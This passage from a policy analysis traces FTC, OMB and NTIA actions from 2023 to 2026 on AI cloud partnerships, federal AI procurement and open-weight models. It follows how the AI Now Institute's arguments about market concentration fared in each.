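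The FTC addressed both situations in early 2024. In January, its staff warned companies that provide AI models to other businesses to keep their promises about customers' data, including any promise not to train on it. In February, they warned that a company that quietly rewrites its terms of service to permit AI training could be acting unfairly or deceptively. This gave AI Now part of the clarity it wanted. But the warnings were mainly about broken promises and hidden changes, so a company that clearly disclosed its plans from the start faced much less legal risk. AI Now wanted limits that would apply regardless of a company's terms.

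The FTC later withdrew some of its guidance on AI. Bellan (2025) reported in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* that the agency had taken down three posts. None was about cloud computing or training data.

### The study of AI partnerships

On 25 January 2024 the Commission used its 6(b) powers to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. That day the FTC (2024) also held a public summit on AI, with panels on chips, cloud computing and training data. The FTC later listed the 2023 cloud inquiry among the events that came before its 6(b) study of the partnerships, which is the clearest link between the docket and further action.

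The staff report came out on 17 January 2025. By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of the money flowed back to the investors, because the developers had committed to spend billions of dollars on their partners' clouds. At least one agreement effectively stopped a developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

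The partnerships also gave the cloud companies confidential information. One saw its partner's revenue trends every week, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. AI Now had written mostly about cloud companies using consumers' data, and had said little about what they might learn from the developers they funded.

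FTC staff agreed with AI Now that scarce compute, CUDA and the cost of switching clouds could all limit competition, but they did not recommend separation or assess whether anyone had broken the law. The FTC's post accompanying the report still listed as an open question how cloud companies might steer customers towards their own models, the favouritism AI Now had warned about 19 months earlier.

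The report has many redactions, and its readable text does not mention AI Now. It cites Engine's comment from the cloud docket, so staff were willing to credit a commenter who supplied a useful fact. AI Now's arguments about chips and switching costs may still have informed the report, but many of them came from published research and news articles that staff could read directly.

All five commissioners voted to publish, according to the FTC. But Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the section on possible effects. He advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He also wrote that the agency must stop large technology companies from trying to blunt competition by controlling AI developers. He became chair three days later.

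In *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the lawyers Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025) thought the report and the incoming majority's statements indicated where antitrust enforcement was heading. Seven months later, Troutman Pepper Locke still called the report's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

### New clouds and changed partnerships

The partnerships began to change within days of the report. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. In return OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

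Anthropic also added partners. In November 2025 it committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon, already one of Anthropic's main backers, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The largest developers could now make cloud companies compete for their business, which Vipra and Myers West had not foreseen. But the same three cloud companies still supplied much of the developers' compute, and had acquired stakes in more of the developers they compete with.

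Newer cloud companies grew quickly as well. Oracle won very large contracts from OpenAI, and CoreWeave, which AI Now had named as a small company in 2023, went public in March 2025. CoreWeave's growth supports NetChoice's claim that newcomers can enter the market, but it relied heavily on established companies. Nvidia supplied its chips, and Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024.

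## 2023 and 2024: government use of AI and open-weight models

The federal government also buys AI, so its purchases can influence the market. On 3 November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a request for comments on a draft memorandum about federal agencies' use of AI (Federal Register, 2023). According to JD Supra (2023), the draft covered governance, innovation and risk, and the comment period ended on 5 December.

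In its draft memorandum on AI, OMB presumed that certain uses of AI affect people's rights and set minimum practices that agencies had to follow before using AI in those ways. Friedler and Chen (2023), writing for the research institute Data & Society in *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*, praised both features and urged OMB to keep them, but AI Now was more critical.

### What AI Now told OMB

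The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Submission to the Office and Management and Budget on AI* (2023) warned that parts of the draft could encourage "reckless, wasteful and misguided adoption of AI". The institute wanted agencies to ask first whether a task needed AI. It also expected them to rely too heavily on waivers, which let an agency skip some required practices, and asked for safeguards against granting waivers routinely.

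AI Now's best example was Michigan, where a state computer system had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the accusations. The case shows that a bad system can cost more than it saves. But much of the damage came from letting software decide cases without human review, and an agency could make the same mistake with a system it had good reasons to buy.

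The other half of the comment was about competition. AI Now cited an estimate that the government had spent $3.3 billion on AI in the 2022 fiscal year, and feared that pressure to adopt more of it would tie agencies to the dominant companies. It asked OMB to make sure cloud companies charged agencies nothing, or only their costs, for moving data out, and that rival services could connect on equal terms. It also wanted to limit what suppliers could learn from government data, and to have agencies measure how much they relied on each company.

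An agency that kept 10 million gigabytes of records with a cloud company charging 5 cents for every gigabyte moved out would pay $500,000 to leave, before the cost of rebuilding its software. In early 2024, as new European rules on switching approached, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging these fees to customers who left altogether. That removed part of the problem without any action from OMB. Agencies that used two clouds at once could still face charges, though, and rebuilding software usually costs more than moving data.

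### OMB's guidance and its replacement

OMB issued the final guidance, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December to apply the minimum practices to systems that affected rights or safety, or stop using those systems. They had to assess each system's purpose, expected benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions, and arrange an independent review. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice, but had to give written reasons and report the waiver to OMB.

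These rules met some of AI Now's concerns about careless adoption. But AI Now alone can be given little credit for them, because the draft already contained minimum practices and other groups had also commented on it. The guidance did less to address competition. It encouraged agencies to avoid entrenching existing suppliers but set no limit on fees for moving data.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 directed agencies to adopt AI faster, the kind of pressure AI Now had warned about. It kept impact assessments, testing and human oversight for "high-impact" systems but dropped the separate duty to find and reduce discrimination.

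The memorandum on purchasing was closer to what AI Now had wanted. It told agencies to guard against depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. The Biden administration's own purchasing memorandum had addressed many of the same issues in autumn 2024, so these ideas had support in both parties.

The new rules faced a practical test in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their AI services for $1 for a year and Google charged less than 50 cents. Prices that low can draw customers into a product that later becomes expensive to leave. But with three companies making such offers, an agency could also try several products before committing to one.

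### NTIA's request, and the missing comment

On 26 February 2024 NTIA, which advises the president but cannot regulate AI developers, opened a consultation on open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) used the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

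NTIA asked how it should define "open", how long open models took to match closed ones, and how the risks of the two compared. It also raised AI Now's usual subject, concentration, writing that innovation could suffer if only a few organisations had access to these models and that open models could lessen that concern.

No AI Now comment has been found in the docket, NTIA-2023-0009, and none of the 286 endnotes in NTIA's later report cites one. AI Now may still have commented, because NTIA did not cite everyone who wrote, and the institute could have signed a comment that the docket lists under another organisation's name. That same March, AI Now joined a submission to the European Commission on competition and generative AI.

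On 25 March, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent the Commerce Department the best-known joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signers included Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Data & Society. AI Now did not sign it, nor did Kak, Myers West or Whittaker.

### Why open weights might not spread power

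Myers West and Whittaker had already set out their views on openness in an academic paper, *Open (For Business)* (2023), written with David Gray Widder. They acknowledged that openness can let outsiders inspect a system, reuse it and adapt it to new purposes. But companies applied the word "open" to very different products, from models available only through the company's own service to models released with their code, training data and full documentation.

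They argued that even the most open model leaves its users dependent on large companies. Anyone can download the weights for free, but running a large model for thousands of customers takes a lot of compute, and training a competitor takes far more. Many developers also withhold the training data, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. The largest companies already have the cloud services, software tools and customers needed to distribute an AI product widely.

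Widder and colleagues also explained why a company might give away a model that was so expensive to build. Outside programmers find faults, build tools and adapt the model to new uses, and the company can use much of that work for free. If enough people build on the model, its design becomes a standard, which favours the company that knows it best. Google and Meta had already released the main software for building AI models, TensorFlow and PyTorch, on similar terms.

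Meta and Microsoft could both profit from Llama 2, a model that most people could download for free. Meta released it in July 2023 with support from Microsoft, even though it competed with models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions. A Microsoft spokesperson told Reuters that offering a choice of models would help keep its cloud the "go-to" platform for AI work. Meta planned to charge the largest cloud companies for offering Llama 2.

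None of this shows that open weights made competition worse. A startup that runs Llama on rented chips still depends on a cloud company, but it can change clouds and keep its model. A startup that builds on a closed model also depends on the model's developer, which can raise prices or cut off access. Widder and colleagues argue convincingly that open weights cannot break up the industry by themselves, but their case that customers would be no worse off without open weights is much weaker.

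### The case for open weights

Supporters of openness centered their argument on that comparison. In the letter, they asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. If someone could already produce convincing disinformation with a closed image generator or Photoshop, for instance, an open model would add little risk. They accepted that openness could sometimes increase risk, but preferred enforcing specific laws to broadly restricting the publication of weights, which they thought might violate the First Amendment.

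They also expected open models to help small businesses, because a company that starts from someone else's weights avoids most of the cost of training. Mozilla told NTIA that customers can switch suppliers more easily when they aren't tied to one company's service. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted in its comments that some models, such as Mistral 7B, were small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone, without a cloud company. This is a good answer to the argument about compute for simple tasks, but the most capable models in 2024 were too large to run on such devices.

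Marginal risk helps a government decide whether to restrict open weights. Widder and colleagues' paper was about whether openness would reduce the power of large companies, and it did not call for restrictions. Several commenters shared the paper's doubts while opposing restrictions. Civil rights groups including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quoted it at length in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a comment that took its title from NTIA's request. They asked NTIA to adopt the paper's definition of open AI, but still argued that openness would make it easier to check AI systems for discrimination.

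Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, strong supporters of open weights, conceded to NTIA that open models were unlikely to increase competition in the concentrated markets for computing and specialised chips, though they could increase it among products built on the models.

### What NTIA decided

NTIA received 332 comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. A ban would also have made it harder to study the models and gather that evidence.

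The agency adopted marginal risk as its test, in a stricter form than usual. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology. For decisions about restricting weights, a future model also had to add risk beyond that of the open models people had already downloaded, since nobody could recall those.

NTIA recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. The government would identify specific dangers, choose warning signs for each and decide in advance what level of those signs should prompt action. In one example, officials learn that someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to make a weapon from materials sold without legal restrictions. They would then consider limiting access either to such models or to the materials.

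NTIA recognised two weaknesses in the plan. The government did not yet have the capacity to carry it out, and most evidence about a model's dangers comes from studying it after release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. Researchers had already shown that they could remove the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. NTIA proposed studying the best closed models as an early warning, because open models would probably match them within months or years.

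A model's size was also a poor guide to whether it needed monitoring. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell below the executive order's threshold but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

### The competition chapter

AI Now's arguments appear most clearly in the report's chapter on competition. NTIA described a risk there that open weights might create the "perception of more market diversity than actually exists". Many companies could seem to be making AI while a few still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff. NTIA therefore thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, although they could increase competition among the products built on them.

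The agency supported this with figures on the cost of chips. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had only hundreds. NTIA estimated that Meta would spend more than $7 billion on chips that year. By comparison, a federal task force had requested $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers access to computing power.

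NTIA quoted a passage from *Open (For Business)* about technology companies benefiting from "the free labor of open source contributors", and cited the paper in an endnote as evidence that compute costs limit what people can do with open models. Another endnote quoted Mozilla's comment, which also relied on the paper. NTIA twice cited a 2023 study by Jai Vipra, who led the research for AI Now's cloud comment, and the economist Anton Korinek. The study examined why the market for large models tends towards concentration, and how a fault in one widely used model could spread through the economy.

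AI Now's people clearly contributed to NTIA's reasoning, but through published research rather than a formal comment. NTIA had cited Vipra and Korinek in its February request, before it received any comments. It added the warning about apparent diversity in July, after Mozilla and the ACLU's coalition had both brought *Open (For Business)* to the staff's attention. The paper may well have had more influence this way than a comment from AI Now could have, since groups that favoured openness were vouching for it.

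NTIA balanced the warning by quoting a more hopeful FTC staff statement, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, published on 10 July 2024, on the history of open-source software. The staff thought that open-weight models could similarly encourage innovation and competition, give consumers more choice and reduce costs. Their emphasis was more favourable than in June 2023, when FTC staff had warned that companies could attract users with an open product and close it later. In 2025 the FTC removed the 2024 statement from its website, along with two other posts on AI.

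The competition chapter had little effect on NTIA's recommendations, which mostly concerned safety. The agency did suggest supporting the National AI Research Resource. AI Now had told OMB that this programme needed safeguards to prevent the public money from mainly benefiting already dominant companies.

### Later policy and the gap between open and closed models

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but federal policy became more favourable to open models. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called on the government to encourage them. It also noted that companies often had to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers to get enough compute, which most academics and many startups could not afford, and it proposed a better financial market for compute. The administration was much more enthusiastic about open models than AI Now was,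 but it too treated access to compute as a separate problem that free weights would not solve.

The government also did some of the monitoring NTIA wanted. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models and published the results. It found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and were less secure.

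How long officials have to act on such findings depends on how quickly open models match closed ones. In 2024 one commenter told NTIA open models were about a year and a half behind, and another said six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open-weight models, told the agency the gap was shrinking. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2 took about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. NTIA also quoted Meta, which thought no general estimate was possible.

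NTIA called the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones the "policymaking runway". If that gap shrinks, NTIA's plan becomes harder to carry out, because officials have less time to detect a danger, agree on a response and put it into effect.

It also weakens any claim that open models must remain far behind because their developers have less compute. If businesses can get a nearly equal model from several cloud companies, closed developers have less freedom to raise prices. The supporters of openness have a strong case here, and the benefits could reach closer to the top of the market than NTIA expected.

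But the gap measures how well the models perform, while Widder and colleagues were mainly concerned with who controls the resources behind them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, told NTIA that the main obstacle to better open models was funding, which a handful of rich backers could withdraw at any time. Even if an open model matched the best closed one, most businesses would still have to rent the chips to run it.
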